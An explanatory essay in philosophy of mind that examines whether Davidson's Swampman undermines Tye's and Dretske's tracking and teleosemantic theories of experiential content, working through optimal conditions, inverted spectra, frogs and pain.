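# Swampman and Tye's Tracking Theory: Does Content Need an Evolutionary History?

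## What are Swampman and the tracking theory of experience?

Swampman is an imaginary molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. He comes into existence by accident, without ancestors or a past. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced him in 1987. Philosophers of mind have since used him to test theories of what makes a mental state stand for something in the world.

The tracking theory of experience is one of the theories that Swampman challenges. Its most influential defenders are William Lycan, Fred Dretske and Michael Tye. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, describe it as a two-step strategy. The theorist first explains what it is like to have an experience in terms of what the experience represents, and then explains representation in terms of a physical relation called tracking. Roughly, a state tracks a feature of the surroundings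 if it occurs when, and because, that feature is present. If both steps succeed, consciousness is a physical phenomenon.

The difficulty is making "tracking" precise. One popular way appeals to biological purpose, which on the usual account comes from evolution, and Swampman did not evolve.

### Davidson's story

The Swampman story comes from Davidson's essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica moves exactly as Davidson did, and nobody can tell the difference. It leaves the swamp, appears to return his friends' greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on the philosophy of language.

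Davidson held that there is still a difference. The replica cannot recognise his friends; "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". It cannot remember the house. The sound "house" has no meaning when the replica makes it, because the replica never learned it in circumstances that could have given it one. Davidson concluded that the replica means nothing by its words and has no thoughts.

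Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on things outside the person's head. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different substance looks and behaves like water. An inhabitant who is physically just like someone on Earth uses the word "water" for that other substance. Davidson agreed, and thought Swampman showed more directly how two physically similar people can differ in what they mean or think. He was concerned that this seemed to threaten our knowledge of our own minds, because what we think would be settled by outside facts that we may not know.

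Davidson replied by comparing thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin may be indistinguishable even though only one is sunburnt, because the sun caused only one of them. The sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Likewise, a thought can be a state of the head even though its causes help determine what it is about, so outside causes do not by themselves prevent a person from knowing their own thought.

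Evolution plays no part in Davidson's argument. He thinks Swampman lacks a personal history of dealings with houses, friends and words. A footnote adds that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire one, though time could never give him ancestors. In the same footnote, Davidson disclaims originality and credits a very similar example to Stephen Stich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists two other similar cases that predate Davidson's essay, from Christopher Boorse in 1976 and Ruth Millikan in 1984. That entry presents Swampman as a potential objection to Davidson's own theory, which was historical but not evolutionary. In the essay, however, Davidson readily accepts his conclusion about Swampman and remarks that his case for the role of history needs no science fiction.

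Davidson's verdict covers only meaning and thought. Other philosophers asked whether Swampman would feel pain or see red, a question that matters most to those who think experience is a kind of representation.

### Experience as representation

Looking at a bright turquoise patch on a colour card in a paint shop is a very different experience from looking at a dull brown one. Tye (2025) uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia* to introduce **phenomenal character**, which is what it is like for a subject to have an experience.

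**Representationalism** is the view that an experience's phenomenal character is identical with, or at least depends entirely on, what the experience represents. Your experience of the turquoise patch represents a surface as turquoise, and your experience of the brown patch represents one as brown. Representationalists hold that the differences in what the two experiences represent fully explain the differences in how they feel.

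One argument for the view starts from introspection. If you try to attend to your experience of a ripe tomato rather than to the tomato, you are likely to find only the tomato's redness and roundness. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. A second argument, which Bourget and Mendelovici also trace to Tye, is that content and character seem to vary together. If the experience represents the tomato as having a different colour, what it is like to see the tomato changes too. Neither argument is conclusive. Critics answer that with some effort we can notice qualities of the experience itself, and they point to cases such as blurred vision, where the blur does not seem to belong to the object.

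A person who is hallucinating can have an experience as of a red, round thing when nothing red or round is there. Representationalists explain this by saying that the experience falsely represents a red, round thing. This explanation requires a theory of content that allows for **misrepresentation**, which happens when a state occurs but what it represents is absent.

Representing red is not enough for an experience of red, since someone with closed eyes can believe that tomatoes are red without anything looking red to them. Tye therefore identifies phenomenal character with a special kind of content, which he calls PANIC (Poised Abstract Nonconceptual Intentional Content). He does so in a passage of *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) that Frankish reprints in *Consciousness*. The content is poised if it is ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, and abstract if it concerns general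 features, such as shades and shapes, rather than particular objects. It is nonconceptual if the subject can have the experience without having concepts for those features, as most of us lack concepts for the millions of shades we can tell apart. The Swampman case concerns only the last element, intentional content, because it raises the question of what makes a state about anything at all.

### Tracking and the problem of error

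Tracking theorists begin with familiar relations, such as smoke indicating fire. The mercury in a thermometer stands at 38 degrees because the bulb is at 38 degrees, and it would stand higher if the bulb were hotter. In this sense, the height of the mercury tracks temperature. Suppose a person's visual system contains a state, R, that occurs when and because something red is in view. On the simplest tracking theory, this is why R represents red.

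The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simplest version the crude causal theory. On this theory, R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. The theory cannot account for misrepresentation. Suppose someone looks at a white wall under a red lamp, and the wall causes R. We would ordinarily say that the wall looks red but is not, so R misrepresents it. But since white walls under red lamps also cause R, the crude theory implies that R represents something like "a red thing, or a white thing under red light". The wall fits that description, so R is correct.

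The same reasoning applies to every other cause. If pressure on the eyeball, a drug or an electrode can produce R, then R represents each of these too, and does so correctly, so R is never wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the content of the state becomes a long "either this or that".

A thermometer left in direct sunlight may read 40 degrees while the air is at 25. We say the reading is wrong because we use the thermometer to measure the air, but the mercury still tracks the temperature of its own bulb, which is 40 degrees. The causal relation between heat and mercury does not determine whether the reading is about the air or the bulb. The thermometer's users determine that. If we say that a brain state has its content because someone reads it as a sign of something, we still have to explain how the states of the reader's brain get their content.

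The difficulty applies to indication in general. If smoke indicates fire, then wherever there is smoke, there is fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this kind of natural meaning never produces a falsehood. But thoughts can be false, and if representationalism is true, so can experiences. A causal theory therefore has to say which causes determine content and which only lead to error.

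An early proposal, made by Dennis Stampe in 1977, is that a state represents whatever it tracks in suitable conditions. Tree rings illustrate the idea. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings indicates a tree that lived twelve years. In a very bad season, the tree may not add a ring. We can still say that the number of rings gives the tree's age when conditions are normal, and treat the stump with a missing ring as misleading. Likewise, R represents whatever it tracks in suitable conditions, say in ordinary light and with a healthy eye. A white wall under a red lamp falls outside those conditions, so it doesn't affect what R represents, and R can be wrong about it. Tye similarly holds that a state represents whatever it would track under **optimal conditions**.

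The theory now depends on which conditions count. Defining them as the conditions in which R represents things correctly would be circular, since correct representation is what the theory was supposed to explain. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* identifies this as the recurring danger for attempts to separate the causes that fix content from the rest, because they risk tacitly assuming meaning. Some problems also remain under good conditions. Even in perfect light, a dog produces an image on the retina before it produces any recognition of a dog, and a theorist still has to explain why the resulting state represents the dog and not the image.

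### Selected function

The theorist needs a standard for working properly that doesn't refer to meaning, and biology seems to offer one. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Although doctors find the noise useful, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make the noise.

A widely held explanation appeals to evolutionary history. Hearts that pumped well helped animals survive and reproduce, which is part of why animals have hearts today. Natural selection did not favour hearts for their beating sounds, as *Function and Teleology* points out. A trait's **selected function** is the effect for which selection favoured the trait in the past, and which explains why the trait exists now.

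The rival causal-role account defines a part's function as what the part currently contributes to the system that contains it, regardless of ancestry. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* discusses this account alongside the selected-effects account and notes that the causal-role account's breadth is a weakness, because if any causal role counts as a function, a great many effects will qualify.

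A thing can have a selected function and fail to perform it. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what this one can do. This matters for the theory of content because it ought to be possible for an experience to be mistaken, just as a heart can malfunction.

**Teleosemantic** theories use this parallel to explain content by functions, usually selected functions. If R exists in us today because it signalled the presence of red things to our ancestors and so helped them survive and reproduce, then R's function is to signal red. When a white wall under a red lamp triggers R, R fails to do what it was selected for, and we can say that it represents red falsely. Actual theories are more elaborate. Some focus mainly on the systems that use a signal rather than those that produce it, and several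 count learning as a further kind of selection, so a state can acquire a function within one lifetime.

Swampman has no selected functions at the moment he appears. An organ in his chest pumps blood exactly as Davidson's heart did, but it is not there because earlier hearts succeeded. The states of his visual system also lack a history of selection. Even the broader notion of selection gives him no functions, because he has not yet learned anything.

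### Four claims that cannot all be true

Many people find it obvious that Swampman would feel something. If he stubbed his toe on the way out of the swamp, he would shout and hop, and his nerves and brain would change exactly as Davidson's would have. This intuition rests on a principle that many philosophers find plausible, that whether a creature is conscious at a given time, and of what, depends only on its inner physical condition at that time. Anyone who accepts this principle must grant Swampman whatever experiences Davidson was having.

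It is also hard to grant Swampman experiences without granting him states with content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if he has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something red is present, and that seeming is a state with content. A philosopher who follows Davidson in denying that Swampman has thoughts may be much less willing to deny that he is in pain, and granting the pain may require granting some content too. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, in which Swampman was the most important factor keeping them from adopting teleosemantics. The survey gives some idea of how much weight the example carries, though it is slight evidence about the profession and none about Swampman himself.

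The puzzle comes from putting the following claims together:

1. What an experience represents fixes what it is like to have it, so a creature whose states represent nothing has no experiences.
2. The selected function of a state fixes what the state represents, so a state without a selected function represents nothing.
3. Swampman has no selected functions.
4. Swampman has experiences.

If content requires selected function, Swampman's states have no content, because he has no selected functions. If experience requires content, he has no experiences, which contradicts the claim that he has some. His lack of selected functions follows from the story and the definition of selected function, so a philosopher who wants to avoid the contradiction has to reject one of the other claims. One could hold that experiences have a character apart from anything they represent. One could look for a source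 of content that Swampman shares with Davidson, such as his present make-up and relations to his surroundings. Or one could accept, as Dretske did in 1995, that Swampman feels nothing.

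## How does Tye define content, and where does biological function come in?

Tye defines content using the phrase "optimal conditions", without mentioning evolution or function. He brings in evolution only when he explains that phrase. What makes conditions optimal therefore determines how far he accepts one of the four claims behind the Swampman puzzle, that selected function fixes content.

The definition appeared in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* and again, slightly reworded, in Tye's *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000). Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, quotes the later version, which amounts to this:

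> State S of a creature x represents that P just when, if conditions were optimal, x would be in S if and only if P, and because P.

S is a type of inner state, and P is a condition in the world. For example, if S is R, the state that occurs in a person's visual system when something red is in view, then P is the condition that something red is in view.

The 1995 wording, which Berger quotes in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, adds that S belongs to a set of relevant alternative states. This might matter in the way it does for a thermometer, where mercury at the 38-degree mark is informative because it could have stood at another mark. R is likewise one of several colour states that the visual system could have been in. In a 2011 paper, Tye and Brian Cutter turned the definition into an explanation. Gray (2019), in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*, quotes their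 claim that a state represents something "in virtue of" tracking it in optimal conditions, so tracking produces representation rather than just accompanying it.

All three versions predate a large change in Tye's general view of consciousness. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), he describes becoming a panpsychist, roughly someone who holds that the basic constituents of matter have some form of consciousness.

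### The definition clause by clause

The words "if conditions were optimal" make the definition a claim about what would happen in those conditions. Even if a person is drugged, sitting in the dark, or looking at a white wall under a red lamp, red things would still produce R in that person if conditions were optimal. R therefore keeps its content in bad conditions, which is necessary for it to misrepresent anything.

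The claim has to cover the whole range of optimal situations. Suppose we considered only one moment, when someone in good light is looking at a white wall. R does not occur and nothing red is in view, so "R occurs if and only if something red is in view" is true. But "R occurs if and only if a giraffe is in view" is also true. To tell whether R tracks red things or giraffes, we have to ask what would happen across many situations, including some with red things and some with giraffes.

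"If and only if" combines two requirements, and red meets both. In optimal conditions, R must occur only if P, which excludes contents that are too narrow. R cannot represent scarlet, because crimson things also produce it. R must also occur if P, which excludes contents that are too broad. R never occurs without something coloured in view, but it does not represent things merely as coloured, because grass is coloured and does not produce R.

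The "only if" also implies that perceptual error can happen only when conditions are less than optimal, because if R represents red, R never occurs in optimal conditions unless something red is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who mistakes a fox for a dog even in normal viewing conditions. A theorist who accepts this may have to say that the person's state never represented dogs in particular, only members of the dog family. Visual illusions are harder to treat this way. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, even to people with healthy eyes in excellent light. Tye must either find something suboptimal about the drawing or give up the natural description of the experience as an error about length.

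"Because" adds a causal direction. Suppose R always causes a further brain state, N, and nothing else causes N. Then R occurs if and only if N occurs, but R does not represent N, since N does not cause R. The clause also excludes coincidence. If every red thing in some valley happened to be warm, R might correlate perfectly with warmth there, but it would occur because of the colour.

Gray explains that Tye also uses "because" to rule out disjunctive contents. Suppose that in optimal conditions a state occurs if and only if one of two properties is present. On any given occasion, one property or the other causes the state, but their disjunction does not, because only the separate properties have causal powers. So the state does not represent the disjunction. It also does not represent either property alone, since each is sometimes absent when the state occurs. Gray concludes that a state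 has content on this theory only if exactly one property covaries with it in the right way.

That restriction doesn't fit easily with Tye's account of colour. According to Berger, Tye identifies colours with sets of surface reflectances, where a reflectance is the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Surfaces with different reflectances can look the same shade of red. Tye needs the whole set to count as one property with its own causal powers, and a critic could ask why it isn't just a long disjunction of reflectances.

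### The white wall again

Suppose a visitor looks at a white wall under a red lamp and goes into state R. To apply the full definition, we ignore what actually caused R and ask what would cause it in optimal conditions, which we can take for now to include daylight and a healthy eye. In those conditions, red surfaces would cause R because they are red, and nothing else would cause it. So R represents that something red is in view.

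The lamp changes the light that falls on the wall, but the wall is still white because it still reflects all visible wavelengths about equally well. R represents the wall as red, so R is inaccurate. If representationalism is true, the visitor's experience resembles that of seeing a red wall in daylight because R has the same content in both cases.

This reasoning doesn't rely on a prior notion of meaning. Reflectance is a physical property, R is a state of the nervous system, and "because" refers to ordinary causation. Only the word "optimal" is doubtful, because we took it to include daylight and exclude red lamps, and nothing in the definition justifies that.

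### Stampe's fidelity conditions

Stampe made his proposal about suitable conditions in *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*, a paper meant to replace the idea that representations resemble what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it.

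This explains whom the photograph is of, but not how a representation can misdescribe its object. To explain that, Stampe used the suitable conditions, which he called **fidelity conditions**. These vary with the kind of representation. For tree rings, they involve the weather. For a spoken sentence, the speaker must, among other things, know the language and not intend to deceive.

Tye's definition has the same structure as Stampe's, so it faces the same difficulty. Stampe noticed that even in normal weather, wood-boring insects might produce rings in a tree. Jerry Fodor asked what entitled Stampe to say that such rings misrepresent the tree's age. One could just as well say that rings represent "a year's growth or a visit from borers", in which case the insects' rings are accurate. Stampe seemed to have chosen the conditions that gave the answer he wanted.

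Fodor raised a related problem about thoughts in 1984. Even if a brain state means *dog* in good light, why should it still mean *dog* in bad light? Tye can reply that the definition concerns what would happen in optimal conditions, which dimming the lights does not change. But there are also truths about other conditions. If the only light were red, R would occur if and only if a red or a white surface were in view. This is true of the visitor at every moment, and so is the statement about daylight. A theorist who uses the daylight statement to define the content of R has to explain why the red-light statement does not define it instead.

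So the definition gives R no particular content until someone explains "optimal", because what R represents depends on which conditions count as optimal. If they are daylight and a healthy eye, R represents red. If they are the conditions in a photographer's darkroom, R represents something like red-or-white, or nothing if Tye is right about disjunctions. If they include lenses that invert colours, like those of the traveller in a well-known thought experiment, R represents green.

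Stampe held that we apparently have to mention the function of whatever produces representations to specify their fidelity conditions. Tye also appeals to function for creatures like us.

### Working as designed

For evolved creatures, Tye holds that conditions are optimal when the components of the visual system work as evolution designed them to, and do so in the sort of environment for which it designed them. "Designed" is a metaphor here, and a component works as designed when it performs the function for which it was selected.

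Each part accounts for a different kind of error. When a drug or an electrode produces R, a component of the visual system is not doing what it was selected to do. When a red lamp produces R, every component may be working properly, but the surroundings are unsuitable because human colour vision did not evolve in rooms lit only by red lamps. Thick fog or a distance of several miles would also make the surroundings unsuitable.

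Cutter and Tye later broadened the condition slightly. As Gray quotes them, optimal conditions for vision are those that the system was designed for by natural selection "or by some analogous process in the course of ontogenic development". Ontogenic development is an individual's growth over its lifetime, so the addition covers how early experience tunes a young animal's vision. Cutter and Tye apply the same account to the other senses and to pain.

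On Tye's theory, the functions that the visual system was selected to perform determine which conditions are optimal, and R represents whatever it would track in those conditions. R itself need not have a function. Function therefore has a less direct role than in theories such as Dretske's, on which R represents red because R itself has the function of indicating red.

The difference matters for new stimuli. If a chemist produces a dye of a shade that no human ancestor ever saw, the visual state it causes in us cannot have helped our ancestors survive by signalling that shade. On Tye's account, the state can still represent the shade, provided that it would track the shade when the visual system was working as designed. A theory that ties content to the history of each state needs a further explanation of how this state can represent the shade.

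For evolved creatures, Tye accepts that content depends on selected function, by way of the conditions. A creature that did not evolve has no such conditions, so Tye needs a different account of its content. In *Inverted earth*, Speaks (2009) reads Tye's 1995 book as presenting a mixed view, with an evolutionary theory for creatures like us and a different theory for Swampman.

### Inverted colour vision

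The appeal to evolution helps only if evolution determines in enough detail which conditions are optimal. Colour vision gives some reason to doubt that it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a hypothetical case, derived from John Locke, in which strawberries and ripe tomatoes give one person the visual experiences that everyone else gets from grass and cucumbers, and vice versa. Suppose that Ann has normal colour vision and Ben has inverted colour vision. A tomato puts Ann into state R but puts Ben into G, the state Ann is in when she looks at grass. Ben learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines like everyone else, so he calls tomatoes red. He also stops at red lights and picks the ripe fruit, and nothing he says or does reveals the inversion.

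If Ben's visual system is working as it should, then in optimal conditions he is in G if and only if something red is in view, and he is in G because that thing is in view. In that case Ben's G represents red, just as Ann's R does. Representationalism then implies that tomatoes look the same to both of them, so there was never an inversion. To keep the inversion, Tye has to say that Ben's G represents green and that Ben misperceives every tomato he sees. Tye therefore needs a reason to hold that Ben's visual system, unlike Ann's, is not working as designed.

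Jason Ford argued in *Tye-dyed Teleology and the Inverted Spectrum* (2011) that biology cannot supply the reason. Natural selection favours a trait only if it makes a difference to survival or reproduction. By hypothesis, normal and inverted colour vision lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an inverted ancestor could have found any berry that an ancestor of Ann's could find. Selection could favour creatures that tell red from green, but not those in whom red produces R over those in whom red produces G. Ford concluded that no biologically acceptable notion of purpose allows Tye to call normal vision right and inverted vision wrong.

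One might answer that selection works on whatever variants actually exist. If, perhaps, all of our ancestors had Ann's wiring and Ben's is the result of a recent mutation, then Ben's visual system departs from the design he inherited, whether or not this matters to his survival. But a departure from what is usual in a species is not always a malfunction, and Ben's might be harmless. A few people are born with their internal organs in mirror image, with the heart on the right. Such a heart can pump blood well, and it then performs its function even though nearly all of our ancestors had their hearts on the left.

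Ford's case of two populations, Alpha and Beta, makes it harder to appeal to what is usual. Suppose that everyone in Alpha has colour vision like Ann's and everyone in Beta has colour vision like Ben's. Both populations have long lived successfully with their own kind of vision. Neither kind is a defective version of the other, and natural selection has favoured neither. If we say that the Betas misperceive tomatoes, they could say the same of the Alphas with equal justification.

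Tye could judge each population by its own history. Alpha's visual system works as designed when red things produce R, and Beta's when red things produce G. Everyone then perceives tomatoes correctly, and tomatoes look the same to everyone. This view is consistent, but Tye has to deny that the case as described is possible, since the two populations were supposed to have different experiences. Suppose also that Ben is the first of his kind, he misperceives tomatoes, and his descendants become the Beta population. At some point in their history, G must stop representing green and start representing red. Oddly, tomatoes would then come to look different to the Betas although nothing in their brains had changed.

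Another possible reply is that representationalism is an empirical proposal about what experience is, like the proposal that water is H₂O. People could imagine water with a different composition, but this did not refute the chemistry. Similarly, being able to imagine Alpha and Beta does not prove that two such populations could exist. This reply has some force against arguments that rest only on what we can imagine, but less against Ford's main point, which is about biology. If Tye uses natural selection to determine which perceiver is mistaken, he needs the difference between them to be one that natural selection can act on.

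Tye could also question whether an undetectable inversion is possible for creatures with our colour vision. Berger notes that every space of perceptible qualities mapped so far is asymmetrical, so each quality has a unique place in the pattern of similarities and differences. The purest yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the purest blue. If someone's experiences of yellow and blue changed places, their judgements about which colours are light and which are similar might well reveal the swap. Selection could then have a difference to act on. However, Macpherson observes that most representationalists, including Tye, accept that undetectable inversions are possible and try to explain them. Tye would also need more than a detectable difference, since natural selection favours only differences that affect survival or reproduction, and a slightly unusual judgement about the lightness of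 yellow might not affect either.

Ford's argument is strongest if Tye grants that inversion without behavioural difference is possible and also wants the inverted perceiver to be in error. The argument would be considerably weaker if Tye gave up either claim. But many people find the inverted spectrum easy to conceive, which makes its possibility harder to deny. If Tye instead gave up the claim that the inverted perceiver is in error, he would have to say that Ann and Ben have the same experience of tomatoes despite being in different brain states, which a representationalist may be willing to accept.

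### Two states for one colour

Speaks describes a creature that evolved so that two different states both track red. Natural selection gave both states the same function, so there is no dispute about what it favoured.

Suppose the creature's left eye responds to red things with state R1 and its right eye responds with state R2, and it usually opens only one eye at a time. Taken strictly, Tye's definition gives neither state the content we would expect. R1 occurs only if, and because, something red is in view. But the "if" half of the definition fails, since R1 does not occur when the creature sees something red with only its right eye open. R2 fails in the same way when only the left eye is open.

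A natural fix is to give each state its own optimal conditions, so that R1's include an open left eye. Then R1 and R2 both represent red. If the rest of their content is also the same, representationalism implies that they feel the same. Yet R1 and R2 could be as different as the states that red and green things produce in us. Someone who thinks red might look different through the left eye than through the right will regard the creature as a counterexample.

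Tye can ask how the creature would notice the difference. If it noticed that things looked different when it switched eyes, something would presumably seem to it to have changed, and that seeming would be a difference in what its experiences represent. If it noticed nothing, there would be less reason to think there was a difference. The case doesn't refute Tye outright, but further facts about the creature's ancestors won't resolve it.

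### Frogs, flies and injured arms

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Most of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the state that triggers the snapping represents a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. If it represents a fly, the frog has misperceived the pellet, but if it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog has perceived the pellet accurately, even though the pellet isn't food.

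Evolutionary history seems to fit either answer. Ancestral frogs survived because their snapping brought them flies, and it brought them flies because they snapped at small dark moving things. In the environment where the frogs evolved, flies and small dark moving things went together.

Karen Neander argues that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. Martinez, reviewing her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental* under the same title, calls her theory "producer teleosemantics" because it bases content on the functions of the systems that produce representations. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain visible features, which do not include nutritional value. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not misperceiving it, even though the frog fails to get food. A frog could be misperceiving if its visual system were damaged and it snapped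 at something large and pale.

Tye's "because" clause supports the same answer. In the frog's natural surroundings, the state may occur if and only if a fly is near, but it occurs because of the fly's size, darkness and movement. Not everyone likes this result, since it was the food that kept the ancestral frogs alive. Still, the example suggests that evolution and the "because" clause together can sometimes settle what evolution alone leaves open.

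The same clause counts against Tye's own view of pain. In *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, Tye argues that pain experiences normally track tissue damage and so represent it. On his view, a throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder, and a twinge represents mild, brief damage. A person who feels pain in an amputated leg hallucinates the leg, and a person whose heart trouble causes pain in the left arm has an illusion about the arm.

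Gray objects that pain often starts before any damage. A candle held to your forearm starts to hurt while the skin is still intact, because receptors in the skin respond to the intense heat. The receptors and nerves are working properly, and conditions seem to be optimal. Gray argues that, by Tye's definition, the pain represents the extreme intensity of the heat, not damage to the arm. He adds that we should expect this from evolution, since a warning is more useful before an injury than after it.

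Tye also calls the represented quality a "disturbance", which might include changes in tissue not yet harmed. Gray replies that the receptors respond directly to the heat and that the burning candle is an adequate external cause.

Injury also raises a question about optimal conditions. Gray points out that a damaged body is, in an obvious sense, not in optimal condition. If pains in a damaged body occur in suboptimal conditions, they cannot help to fix what pain represents, and damage would be a strange thing for pain to represent. Tye can answer that the relevant conditions are those for the pain system, not the whole body. The pain system in a cut finger with healthy nerves would then be working as designed. This seems right for a clean cut, but inflammation changes the receptors and makes them respond to a light touch. One could call the soreness of a healing wound a misrepresentation,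 since the touch is harmless, or say that selection favoured the increased sensitivity because it protects the wound. Gray thinks it implausible that all the pain that follows an injury is misrepresentation, because that pain contributes so much to recovery.

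## Why did Dretske conclude that Swampman feels nothing?

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske held that having a function is part of what it is to represent anything, and that the functions behind experience come from evolution. Swampman did not evolve, so on this theory he has no such functions and no experiences. Tye uses natural selection only to say which conditions are optimal, so he could look for another standard for creatures that did not evolve, although he later agreed with Dretske.

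### Information and function

Dretske's theory begins with information. A speedometer's pointer carries information about a car's speed because, by physical law, its position varies with the speed. By the standard Dretske had set in 1981, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. Information in this sense is never false. If a loose pointer could stand at 50 while the car was doing 40, a reading of 50 would not carry the information that the car was doing 50.

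Representations can be false, so Dretske defined them in terms of function as well as information. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, gives Dretske's definition as X represents a property F if and only if X has the function of indicating F. Indicating F means carrying information about it, and a thing can have that function but fail to perform it. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, points out that a faulty speedometer can represent a car as going at 100 miles per hour when nothing is going that fast.

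He also distinguishes misrepresenting from not representing at all. An instrument that is switched on and reads 0 when the true value is 5 misrepresents that value. If it is switched off, it may show the same 0, but then it represents nothing.

A speedometer gets its function from the people who make and use it, so Dretske calls its representations conventional. He calls experiences natural representations, because nobody assigned functions to the events in our brains. He thinks natural representations are possible because the senses have the biological function of supplying information, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood.

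### What evolution fixes and what learning changes

Dretske divides natural functions by their origin. A state has a **systemic** function if it belongs to a sensory system that evolved by natural selection to supply that kind of information. It has an **acquired** function if that function comes from the individual's own learning. Experiences are states with systemic functions, and thoughts are states with acquired ones.

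Dretske had already contrasted experience with thought in *Knowledge and the flow of information* (Dretske, 1983). There he distinguished seeing a duck from recognising it as a duck, and described beliefs as structures that have acquired an information-carrying role through learning. He first explained the difference between seeing and recognising by the way each encodes information, but in his 1995 book he explained it by where their functions come from.

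Skokowski illustrates the later version with a speedometer whose dial has no markings. The pointer's position varies with the car's speed and already represents that speed, but a driver could not use it to keep to a limit of 50. Painting numbers on the dial calibrates it. The pointer moves as before, but the driver can now act on the information.

Experience is like the movement of a speedometer's pointer, and belief is like the reading we take from its dial. If a mechanic replaced a dial in miles per hour with one in kilometres, the driver would read 80 instead of 50 with the pointer at the same angle. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Beliefs can go on changing throughout life. In a passage that Macpherson quotes, Dretske says that learning can change what we see something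 *as*, but cannot in the same way change what we see. So how a ripe tomato looks to you depends on the past of your species, even though what you take it to be depends on your own past.

The speedometer analogy also helps explain how a visual state can represent something new, such as a dye in a shade that no human ancestor ever saw. Even if no car of a certain model has ever gone 93 miles per hour, the pointer can represent that speed the first time one does, because the instrument as a whole has the function of indicating speed. Likewise, a visual state can represent the new shade because it belongs to a system whose function is to indicate colours.

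Dretske counts a systemic representation as an experience only if learning can calibrate it into a belief. Skokowski illustrates the need for this condition with zero-crossings, which are roughly the places in an image where light intensity changes sharply. The visual system may have evolved states that register them, but we do not experience them, and nobody can learn to form beliefs directly from those states.

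Lalor (1999), in *Intentionality and Qualia*, objects that Dretske ties the content of experience too rigidly to evolution. Lalor asks why a creature's green-detector should not become a red-detector if it adapted to respond to red things. Dretske can allow this over many generations, because selection could give the state a new function, but not within one life. Cutter and Tye's version of the tracking theory is more lenient because it also takes into account how a young animal's senses develop.

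### The argument about Swampman

Dretske's verdict takes only a few steps:

1. What an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents.
2. A state represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property.
3. The functions that matter for experience come from natural selection.
4. Natural selection played no part in producing Swampman's senses.
5. So Swampman's states lack the functions that experience requires, and he feels nothing.

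Swampman's states carry information. His visual state R occurs when, and because, something red is in front of him, just as Davidson's did. But R lacks the function of indicating red, and only because of the third premise. If a part's function were whatever it now contributes to the system that contains it, as the causal-role account holds, Swampman's eyes would have functions as soon as he appeared. The first two premises would then allow him experiences.

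Dretske's conclusion depends mainly on the third premise, although he needs the first to get from a conclusion about content to one about feeling. Some philosophers support the third premise by arguing that biological kinds are historical in any case.

Dretske concluded that Swampman has no experience at all, which is more extreme than saying he sees the world wrongly. Swampman's states can't even be mistaken, just as an instrument that is switched off can't give a wrong reading. He lacks even the experience of darkness that someone in a dark room has.

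Davidson thought that Swampman needed only time to acquire thoughts. On Dretske's theory, learning might eventually give some of Swampman's states acquired functions, and so give him beliefs, but it could never give him the evolutionary history that experience requires. He might then believe that a tomato was red even though it had never looked red to him. Dretske could avoid this odd result by saying that learning can only calibrate states that already represent something, but then Swampman could never have thoughts either.

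### Twin-Tercel

Dretske tried to make the verdict easier to accept by starting with a machine. In "Absent Qualia" (1996), he imagines that a whirlwind happens to assemble Twin-Tercel, a molecule-for-molecule copy of his own Toyota Tercel. Both cars have a dashboard pointer connected to the fuel tank. In Dretske's car, the pointer represents the amount of fuel. As *Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains, he thinks that the pointer in Twin-Tercel represents nothing, because it lacks the function of indicating the fuel level.

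Suppose both pointers stick at "full" and both tanks then run dry. The gauge in Dretske's car is broken, and its reading is false. It is harder to say what is wrong with the gauge in Twin-Tercel. Nobody put it there to show the fuel level, so it has not failed at anything by staying still.

The example makes a good case that physically identical things can differ in what they represent. It also suggests that a state can vary reliably with something without representing it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* similarly compares a model aeroplane with a rock that happens to have the same shape. The model represents a kind of plane, but the rock does not, because nothing about the rock's origin makes it *supposed* to match a plane.

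However, Dretske himself classifies a fuel gauge as a conventional representation, and its function comes from its makers and users. Twin-Tercel has no makers, so its gauge lacks the kind of function that makers give. This does not show that a natural function also needs a history. Our brains have no makers either, yet Dretske thinks they represent things.

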